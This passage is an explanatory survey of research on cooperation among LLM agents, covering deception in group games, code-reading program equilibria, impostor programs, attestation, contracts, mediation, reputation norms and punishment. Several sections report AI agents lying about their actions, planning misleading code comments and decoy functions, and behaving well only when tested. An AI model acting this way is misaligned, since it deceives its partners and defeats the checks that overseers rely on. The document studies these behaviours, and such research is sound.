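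The benevolent agents were also less cooperative than their name suggests. With 10% errors, two agents that always tried to cooperate would earn 2.89 each per round, and two that always tried to defect would earn 1.29. Pairs of benevolent agents earned 1.90 and pairs of neutral agents earned 2.33, so replacing neutral agents with benevolent ones would lower the average payoff by 18%. When the two types played each other, the benevolent agent earned half a point more per round, so it must have defected against a cooperating partner in about three more rounds per game than the neutral agent did. The instruction to defend their score may have made benevolent agents too quick to retaliate, since they played much like a strict version of Tit for Tat.

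### The same lie told to a group

The same study found that agents in groups of four benefited from deception. In the game it used, each agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution, and only the harvesters share the apples. Pollution rises by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so the group needs two cleaners on average. If too few agents clean, the apple supply shrinks and eventually disappears. Messages go to the whole group.

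The table shows apples per round when one newcomer joined three residents of another type.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages | Newcomer, without | Each resident, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
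| Benevolent among neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| Neutral among deceptive | 0.90 | 3.45 | 0.85 | 2.51 |

A deceiver among benevolent agents earned 7.13 apples with messages and 3.76 without. In both cases it almost certainly earned more than agents in groups without a deceiver, which it must do to invade, because no group in the table collected more than 11.5 apples per round, or 2.9 per member. Cooperators were therefore already vulnerable without messages, and talking made them much more vulnerable.

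The deceiver claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The residents could see each lie a round later, because their prompts listed everyone's past moves. In a pair, the partner could respond by defecting, but residents in the group could only respond by cleaning less, which would have left them with fewer apples too.

In groups with a deceiver, residents cleaned more with messages (71% to 78% of the time) than without them (62% to 63%). At the lower rates, three residents remove about 7.5 units of pollution per round, slightly less than the 8 that accumulate, so the deceiver has to clean occasionally to keep the supply intact. At the higher rates, they remove between 8.5 and 9.4 units, which is enough to keep the supply intact even if the deceiver never cleans.

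Messages didn't help every newcomer. A neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03 apples without messages but 1.50 with them. Talking protected the residents from a selfish agent that mostly told the truth, but not from one that lied.

The deceiver's gain was also larger than its companions' loss. Honest agents that could talk sometimes cleaned too much and left apples unharvested. When agents could exchange messages, groups of three benevolent agents collected 11.27 apples in total with a deceiver and 8.67 with a neutral newcomer. A platform operator who monitored only total output might conclude that the deceiver had improved the group.

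All these results come from one small model. The same model almost always cooperated in *The Memory Curse*, so a different prompt could change the payoffs considerably.

### Programs that read each other

A promise is weak evidence of what an agent will do, because the agent's code determines its actions, not the promise. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

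The simplest example is CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 when he introduced the idea. It has one rule: cooperate if the partner's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defect. Here is what happens in a single round with the usual payoffs:

1. Two CliqueBots meet. Each compares the two programs, finds no difference and cooperates. Both earn 3.
2. One player submits a constant defector instead. CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so the player that switched earns 1.
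3. The player tries a program that always cooperates. CliqueBot again finds a difference and defects, and the player earns 0.

No switch earns more than 1, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. They cooperate without any future rounds in which to retaliate.

CliqueBot passes the 1973 test for evolutionary stability, which no strategy does in long, error-free partnerships. It defects against every variant, even harmless ones, so none can match its score and spread by chance. It can also invade a population of constant defectors from any starting share, because it earns the same as they do against defectors and 3 against its own kind.

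This security also prevents cooperation between slightly different versions of CliqueBot. Suppose two developers release versions that make up 60% and 40% of the population. Each version defects against the other, so they average 2.2 and 1.8 points instead of 3. An updated version would do even worse at first, since every agent still running the old one would defect against it.

A more tolerant program would look at what its partner's code does, not how it is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that try to prove things about each other. One of them, DupocBot, searches for a short enough proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no partner can exploit it.

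Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, it says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof existed, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so a proof does exist.

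*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. A program can instead simulate its partner and respond to what the partner does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running the simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 levels on average.

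Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator equation to simulate populations of eight programs, including unconditional cooperators and defectors. Every population ended in full cooperation, but the surviving programs differed in how well they could resist invaders. TitForTatBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Another program, OBot, meets that condition but defects against TitForTatBot, so it can invade a population of TitForTatBots. None of the other seven programs could invade a population of DupocBots.

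Even DupocBot is open to indirect invasion, because unconditional cooperators earn the same as it does. With the usual payoffs, a constant defector earns more than the residents once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population.

Reading code could also deter free-riders in large groups, at least in theory. Suppose each agent contributes only if everybody else in its group runs the same program. A free-rider then never receives anything from the others, so it can't spread, whatever share of the population it starts with. It can still stop the others in its own group from contributing, as it does among strict reciprocators.

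### How much do agents need to know?

Real agents will rarely know exactly what program their partner is running, so Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of this uncertainty each agent could remove, from 0% (no information) to 100% (complete certainty). They also varied the confidence threshold a program had to reach before it cooperated.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs needed 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium was mutual defection if agents could remove 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate once they removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed complete information. The results of a few match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about proof length. If the answer assumed here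 is wrong, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

These thresholds apply to eight simple programs and can't be carried over to real agents. The researchers also worry about too much cooperation, because agents meant to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

### Language models as programmers

Language models are fairly good at reading strategic code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

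Agents may be able to read each other's code accurately enough to protect cooperators. In a one-round game, agents could cooperate only if they judge their partner's code to be cooperative. If each judgement has an 88% chance of being right, these agents earn an average of 2.87 from each other, while a constant defector earns 1.48 from them. The defector earns less than they do as long as accuracy is above about 63%. This assumes that defectors don't write their code to mislead readers.

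Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Moonshot's Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents were told to maximise their score cooperatively, some were allowed to use deception and some were told only to maximise their score. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Each pair rewrote its programs over ten stages, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

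They used the resulting payoffs to predict which type would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start. "Deceptive" describes the agents' instructions, so a deceptive population may still have cooperated often. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents, and programs for this game generally became simpler and closer to Tit for Tat.

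In the second game, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Unlike in the first game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that reciprocity is harder to program in this game because agents also have to plan their movements. If both players took every coin they could reach, regardless of colour, they would average zero points, because the 1 point earned from each coin would be offset by an average loss of 1.

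It is also unclear how much reading code contributed to cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later, when they relied more on past moves. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

A separate test suggests that models can write a less brittle version of CliqueBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar code, without letting the two players coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 rounds that followed mutual cooperation. But the test included no exploiters, and a defector could copy most of a cooperative program and change only the line that chooses its move.

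### When the code shown is not the code run

An agent can mislead readers without hiding its code. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to use misleading comments and a decoy function resembling a simple greedy rule to disguise a program that predicted its opponent's next move. The finished program contained neither, so a careful reader could have worked out what it did.

An agent that showed one program and ran another would be a more serious problem. Suppose an impostor shows CliqueBot's code but always defects. It earns 5 from each CliqueBot, while they earn 3 from each other, so it spreads. If agents detected the swap with probability q, the impostor would average 5 − 4q. They would have to detect it more than half the time to keep the impostor out, even if they never mistook a genuine CliqueBot for an impostor.

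Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move it likes. Then the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game, which in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The same problem affects agents that test each other by asking questions. If an agent can tell a test from a real interaction, it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards.

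Special hardware could expose an impostor that displays CliqueBot's code but runs something else. Some processors have a protected area that can issue a signed statement about the code running inside it, a process called remote attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how this lets an outsider confirm that a program is the expected one without inspecting the machine.

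Attestation is less useful if the developer keeps the code secret. The partner then learns that a particular program ran correctly, but not whether that program cooperates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses a possible solution, in which a language model inside the protected area inspects the secret code and publishes only its assessment. The hardware ties this assessment to the exact code inspected. Partners would still have to trust the model's judgement. An agent's abilities could also change after the check, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can acquire new tools without telling anyone.

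For most current agents, the readable code also determines only a small part of their behaviour. If the code just passes the situation to a language model and carries out the reply, a partner would have to understand the model itself. The Gemma study suggests how this might work. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity perfectly separated deceptive agents' planned defections from accidental ones, while a classifier using their private reasoning did no better than chance. But there were only 25 accidental cases, and the researchers took the reading just as the model was stating its move, when its choice should be easy to detect. To protect itself, a partner would need the reading before making its own move, along with proof that the reading came from the model it was playing against.

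## Which rules and institutions keep exploiters from spreading?

The operator of a marketplace for agents sets the terms on which they interact, though it usually can't inspect its users' models or change their goals. It can match the same partners repeatedly, publish their records, enforce agreements between them or fine free-riders. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such arrangements while keeping the models and games the same.

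The four stronger entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The two weaker ones were GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, so any cooperation had to come from the rules, not from an instruction to be nice. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

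They played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. The second player makes this choice without knowing if the first invested. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the lower-priced seller gets 2 points more and the higher-priced seller gets 2 points less, so each wants to undercut the other.

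### Four ways to make cheating unprofitable

In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that both cooperate get 2 points each, and two that both defect get 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Repetition can keep defectors from spreading here, as in Axelrod's analysis. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Over a match of that length, a constant defector would collect 7 points from a Tit for Tat player, while two Tit for Tat players would collect 10 each. Tit for Tat spreads once it makes up more than a quarter of the population.

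Under a reputation system, agents change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before, so an agent that defects loses the cooperation of strangers. One version showed the results of a partner's last few encounters. A more detailed version also showed the earlier encounters of the agents that partner had met, and so on.

Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party that follows a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate, and to defect on the delegator's behalf if only one does. Two agents that delegate get 2 points each. An agent that refuses and defects against a delegator gets only 1, because the mediator defects too. Delegating is also safe, since a delegator that meets a defector gets 1 point, the same as if it had defected. CliqueBot offers similar protection, but mediation doesn't require the two agents to run identical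 code.

Contracts let agents promise each other payments that depend on their actions. Suppose two agents each agree to pay the other 2 points for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 points, pays 2 and keeps 1, while the cooperator ends up with 2. Once both have signed, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

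The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, the group voted on the proposals, and the agents then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements. For repetition and reputation, the proof requires that future rounds be likely enough, and for reputation it also requires complete records of the detailed kind. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four. An agent gains nothing by delegating when nobody else does, or by accepting a contract that the others reject. So agents could sustain cooperation, but the proof doesn't show that they would reach it.

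### What happened before and after selection

Tewolde and colleagues scored welfare from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. They first averaged welfare over all match-ups, then used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models with the highest payoffs. Each model began with an equal share of the population.

| Arrangement | Welfare before selection | Welfare after selection |
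|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, detailed record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers left reputation out of the simulation, which needs a payoff for each combination of models. Reputation doesn't provide one because an agent's results depend on every agent it has met.

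The averages hide large differences between games. Converting the results for each game to the same scale gives these figures for the starting mix:

| Game | None | Repetition | Reputation, simple record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
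| Public goods, three players | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Repetition did best in the Trust Game but poorly in the public goods game, where an agent can't withhold its contribution from just one other player. Contracts avoid this problem because they make the agent that defects pay. In 94% of cases, the contract that a model proposed for the public goods game would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

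One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because weaker models could sign a contract they couldn't have written. They had more trouble with mediation, where GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning plan was sound. This helps explain why contracts did better in the starting mix.

### Why selection helped

Without any rules or institutions to support cooperation, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated often. It scored −0.13 on average, less than it would have scored in a population of defectors, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, partly by exploiting GPT-4o. Selection then removed GPT-4o, which left the other models with no frequent cooperator to exploit.

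Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the models that cooperated reliably with each other earned the most. Selection removed the models that cooperated badly, which also improved the results of the rest. Each cell in the table below shows what a model earned in the starting mix, followed by what it would earn against the final population.

| Model | No arrangement | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
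|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 → −0.06 | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 1.00 | 1.14 → 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 → −0.02 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.99 | 1.06 → 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 → −0.03 | 0.62 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.56 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 → −0.06 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.71 |
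| GPT-4o | −0.13 → −0.34 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.45 → 0.37 |

The second figures show roughly whether each model could invade. Under the three successful arrangements, the final populations earned 0.99 to 1.00, while a rare newcomer running GPT-4o or Qwen would earn 0.25 to 0.71, so it wouldn't spread.

However, GPT-4o and Qwen were mostly incompetent rather than cunning. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". These arrangements eliminate confused agents, but that is weak evidence that they would stop an agent designed to exploit them.

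Contracts also created a new way for agents to lose. In the starting mix, both versions of Gemini scored above 1, which is more than they would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. The gap was widest in the public goods game, where Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude 0.85. Full cooperation in that game yields 1.5 points, and universal defection yields 1. The spread of Claude's results suggests that it scored normally in two of the three repeats and lost heavily in the other.

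Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts, but that this problem usually went away as the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen, became rarer. In one simulation of the public goods game, Qwen was the second-best model at the start and the second-worst at the end, while Claude survived. Like Harrington in Axelrod's simulation, Qwen had done well only against the original mix of opponents.

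### How far these results go

The researchers ran each match-up only three times, and the simulated selection was strong enough to magnify small differences. At each of its 1,000 steps, a model's share grew in proportion to e^(0.1 × payoff). If a model always earned 0.1 less than a rival, its share relative to the rival's would shrink by a factor of about 22,000. A few lucky games could therefore decide which model won. The high final welfare is more reliable, because it appeared in all four games under all three arrangements.

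The even starting mix also favoured cooperation. Four of the six entrants were capable models, and two of them were versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Since universal defection is still an equilibrium, a population that began with very few cooperators might have kept defecting, at least under repetition.

The researchers also didn't reintroduce any invaders once the population had settled. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with mediation, Claude and the version of Gemini without reasoning would both earn exactly 2 points against the final population, so their shares could drift. A population that drifted towards the more trusting of the two might be vulnerable to a newcomer that nobody tested. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists deceptive and exploitative adversaries among the topics still to be studied.

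The simulations also assumed perfect enforcement. Every payment under a contract went through, and every mediator followed its published plan. Real agents from rival companies would need an institution that both sides trusted to enforce the payments and keep mediators to their plans.

### What counts as a good reputation?

Reputation did worst, and the models seem not to have known how to interpret each other's records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simple record, welfare fell from 0.54 when each round had a 70% chance of leading to another to 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%. It should have risen, because a good reputation is more useful the longer an agent can use it. Adding detail to the record also made results worse.

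Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation are easier to understand because they state what changes. With a record, each agent has to decide for itself what the past means. The agents also had no way to agree on an interpretation, though most theories of reputation assume a shared one.

In theories of cooperation based on reputation, a social norm is a rule for deciding whether an action earns a good or a bad reputation. These theories usually use the donor game, in which helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient a benefit b. The two may never meet again, so any later help for the donor may have to come from somebody else, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

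The simplest norm is image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. Suppose help takes c from the donor and gives b to the recipient, everyone helps only those in good standing, and donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q. An agent that never helps saves c each time it is the donor and loses b with probability q each time it is the recipient. Refusing therefore leaves it worse off if qb > c. If b is five times c, donors need to know reputations more than 20% of the time.

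Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation, so it does better to help everyone and leave it to others to refuse cheats. Such an agent is a second-order free-rider because it helps others but does not help enforce cooperation. If these agents become common, cheats can spread, just as defectors can spread once unconditional cooperators have drifted into a Tit for Tat population.

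Better norms take the recipient's standing into account. Under all four norms in this table, helping someone in good standing is good and refusing them is bad. The norms differ in how a donor is judged for helping or refusing someone in bad standing.

| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
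| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The last column comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which simulated populations of 100 in which help was worth five times what the helper gave up, mistakes happened 1% of the time and everyone agreed on everyone's reputation. Stern judging did best because it rewards agents for refusing to help cheats and penalises second-order free-riders. Under shunning, anyone who meets a cheat gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

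### Language models as judges

Pires and colleagues tested which of these norms language models apply when people ask them to judge others. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person deserved a good or a bad reputation. All the models except the old Llama 2 7B broadly agreed about how to treat people in good standing.

The models disagreed about how to judge behaviour towards people in bad standing. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, a range that gave cooperation levels of about 0.5 to 0.75 in the simulation. Newer versions were usually closer to simple standing than older ones, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The judgements also varied with the situation and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people's names.

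Llama's advantage disappeared when each observer kept private opinions. Its norm produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. To see why, suppose two observers disagree about whether a recipient is good. Under stern judging, they will also disagree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses, so one disagreement leads to others. Under image scoring, they will agree about the donor because the recipient's reputation doesn't matter.

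The best norm for a platform depends on whether it keeps one public record or lets agents form their own views of each other. Asking for more cooperation may not help. When Pires and colleagues told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. With a public record, that shift would lower cooperation for a model that started near simple standing.

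These results cover language models only as judges, and the simulated population consisted of simple strategies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, though *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) still finds language models too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably over the long run.

The same paper extends the theory to groups and finds that every stable cooperative norm follows the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". This is much like the strict rule for public goods games and has the same drawback, since larger groups are more likely to contain someone in bad standing.

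### Reputation over ten generations

An earlier experiment had more success with reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of a model play a donor game for twelve rounds. A donor could give up any part of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't repay each other directly. The donor could see what the recipient had last given to another agent, what that other agent had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

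The richer half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more cooperative over ten generations, but only in three of its five runs. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population falls into mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. That would be consistent with theory, but five runs are too few to locate the threshold.

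When these agents saw only one step of history instead of three, cooperation rose less among Claude agents, and the smaller gains among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the detailed record made cooperation worse. The results may differ because Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers could read the survivors' strategies, so the population could develop a common way of interpreting the history.

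All these models are old, and each population contained copies of a single model. The experiment shows that a norm can develop among similar agents, but it doesn't test whether the norm would survive an invading model from another developer.

### Who pays for punishment?

A punisher in a donor game loses nothing by withholding help, but fining someone usually takes effort or money. In the doubling public goods game for four players, a lone free-rider earns 2.5 points and the three contributors earn 1.5 each. If one contributor spends 0.2 points to fine the free-rider 0.6, the free-rider is left with 1.9, less than the 2 points each agent earns in groups where everyone contributes, so it can't spread. But the punisher is left with 1.3 points, while the two contributors that didn't punish still have 1.5.

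Punishment is an efficient way to protect a large group. In a group of 64, a lone free-rider earns 0.97 points more than agents in fully cooperative groups. At the same three-to-one rate, the other 63 agents could cancel that gain by giving up 0.32 points in total, or 0.005 each. If they stopped contributing instead, each would lose about half its earnings over 20 rounds. Even so, every agent would rather leave the punishing to others, a problem that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call a second-order dilemma.

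When there are no free-riders, punishers and non-punishers earn the same payoff, so non-punishers can spread by chance. When free-riders appear, non-punishers earn more than punishers. Punishers will therefore slowly disappear unless something lowers the payoff of agents that don't punish.

One solution is to punish those who don't punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried this with eight agents running Llama 3 70B, using a model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992. The agents played the Diner's Dilemma in groups of four, and each followed one of four strategies set by its prompt:

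- Moralists order the cheap meal and punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish.
- Punishers order the cheap meal and punish only defectors.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until somebody punishes them, then cooperate from that point on.

After each meal, an agent could copy the strategy of a more successful one. When the researchers didn't specify how many points a punishment took away, reluctant cooperators came to dominate both starting mixes they tried. When a punishment took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from its target, moralists and punishers came to dominate instead.

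This test supports the accounting above but is preliminary, with only six runs of ten meals each, one run for each combination of starting mix and punishment cost. At least half the agents started as moralists or punishers, so the runs don't show that punishment could become established when few agents punish at first. The prompts also told agents when to punish, so it's unclear whether they would choose to bear that cost without being told to.

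Punishing those who don't punish has a further drawback. It can sustain a rule that harms everyone, as long as agents lose more by breaking the rule than by following it, as Boyd and Richerson argue in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Language models often punish badly when left to decide for themselves. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish didn't increase cooperation at any model size tested, although it does in comparable experiments with people. The agents even tended to punish high contributors more. The study had to convert the agents' written answers into numbers, which may have introduced some errors.

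Vallinder and Hughes also let their agents punish others by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without this option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of cases across all five runs. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to deter free-riders, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

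A platform can avoid the second-order dilemma by doing the punishing itself. In the doubling public goods game with a group of n agents, a fine deters a lone free-rider if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1 − 2/n. In a group of 64, an operator that catches half of all free-riding would need to set the fine at about 2 points, roughly what a cooperative agent earns in a round. The operator would also have to know which agent was responsible, so fines wouldn't work for fully anonymous assistants.

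An agent with the power to punish others also needs oversight. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a public goods game where one agent, the leader, sees everyone's contributions and can fine the others, but nobody can fine the leader. Exploiters may then gain more by becoming or influencing the leader than by free-riding.

### Does it matter who meets whom?

A platform can also decide which agents deal with each other. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) cites a simple rule from evolutionary theory for agents on a fixed network. If helping a neighbour costs c and is worth b to the neighbour, selection favours cooperation when

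b/c > k,

where k is the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times its cost.

The rule applies even to agents that help all their neighbours unconditionally. It assumes that selection is weak and that when an agent drops out, its neighbours compete to fill the gap with copies of themselves. A cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, or kc in total. Because copies end up next to each other, it has on average one more cooperative neighbour than a defector competing for the same gap. That extra neighbour gives it b, so cooperators do better if b is greater than kc.

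The rule depends on agents copying successful neighbours, but agents in several experiments with language models did not do this by design. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with about 600 AI agents, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with all its neighbours. Each player had four neighbours in the regular network and between 2 and 16 in the uneven one. The table shows how often people and Llama 4 agents cooperated.

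| | Same neighbours throughout | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| People, regular network | 37% | 29% |
| People, uneven network | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 4, regular network | 29% | 24% |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31% | 36% |

People cooperated more when they kept the same neighbours. Llama 4 did so only in the regular network, and differences of 5 percentage points could be due to chance. The shape of the network made little difference to how much people or Llama 4 cooperated when neighbours stayed the same. The choice of model mattered much more, since the nine models tested on the regular network cooperated at very different rates.

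*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) found that clusters can reduce a group's welfare. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played together in one group, and the researchers varied which agents could see each other's past moves. In the public goods game, the group did best when agents could not see each other's individual moves. In this game and two others where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a single bridge, which produced 13% to 33% less welfare than the best arrangement.

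Clusters protect cooperators in evolutionary models because agents copy the neighbours that earn the most. In Ilami and Heydari's study, agents could see each other's actions but not their earnings. The agents mostly imitated low contributions, which then became entrenched in each cluster. The study used one small AI model, so agents running on other models might imitate cooperation instead.

Network structure seemed to matter more when strategies could spread. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* simulated 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations. The agents passed on strategies written in ordinary language, with changes. Cooperation was highest in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few. It swung wildly when every agent was connected to every other, or when all connections ran through one central agent. Shortcuts between distant parts of a network may also be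 risky. *NetworkGames* (2025) reports that they made cooperation less stable by helping defection spread.

Even so, the choice of model can affect cooperation more than the network does. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), populations of Mistral agents cooperated fully on all three types of network tested, and populations of Llama 3 agents cooperated almost fully. Gemma 3 and Phi-3 agents cooperated much less.

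## How much do these experiments tell us about deployed agents?

For many of the results so far, researchers let a few types of agent play each other, put the average payoffs in a table, and calculated from it which types would spread. A norm can pass this test and still be vulnerable to an exploiter that nobody thought to include, because under the replicator equation a type that is absent at the start stays absent.

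### The invader nobody tried

Suppose a study tests Tit for Tat against constant defectors and unconditional cooperators, and partners play 2.5 rounds on average (w = 0.6). A Tit for Tat player earns an average of 7.5 points with another Tit for Tat player, while a defector earns 6.5. The study would correctly show that a few defectors can't invade a large population of Tit for Tat players.

An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, earns 5 points against Tit for Tat in every odd round and nothing in every even one. Its expected total is 5/(1 − w²) = 7.8, so it can invade. It spreads until it makes up half the population, when the average payoff has fallen to 6.1. A constant defector would then earn 6.4, so it can invade too, although the study had ruled this out.

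A stronger test holds the residents fixed and searches for the strategy that earns the most against them, known as a best response. Tit for Tat's move depends only on its partner's last move, so an invader only has to choose one move for when Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and one for when it is about to defect. The possible choices give three totals: 7.5 for always cooperating, 6.5 for always defecting and 7.8 for alternating. If no strategy earned more than the residents earn from each other, no rare newcomer could do better than them, though harmless ones could still spread by chance.

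Searching for the best response to a language model is much harder. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) notes that exact best responses are rarely practical to compute, and describes a loop that uses good responses instead. Researchers solve the game for the strategies they have, look for a strong response to the resulting mixture, add it to the table and solve the game again. The table still only approximates the full game, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that the quality of the approximation depends entirely on which strategies the table includes.

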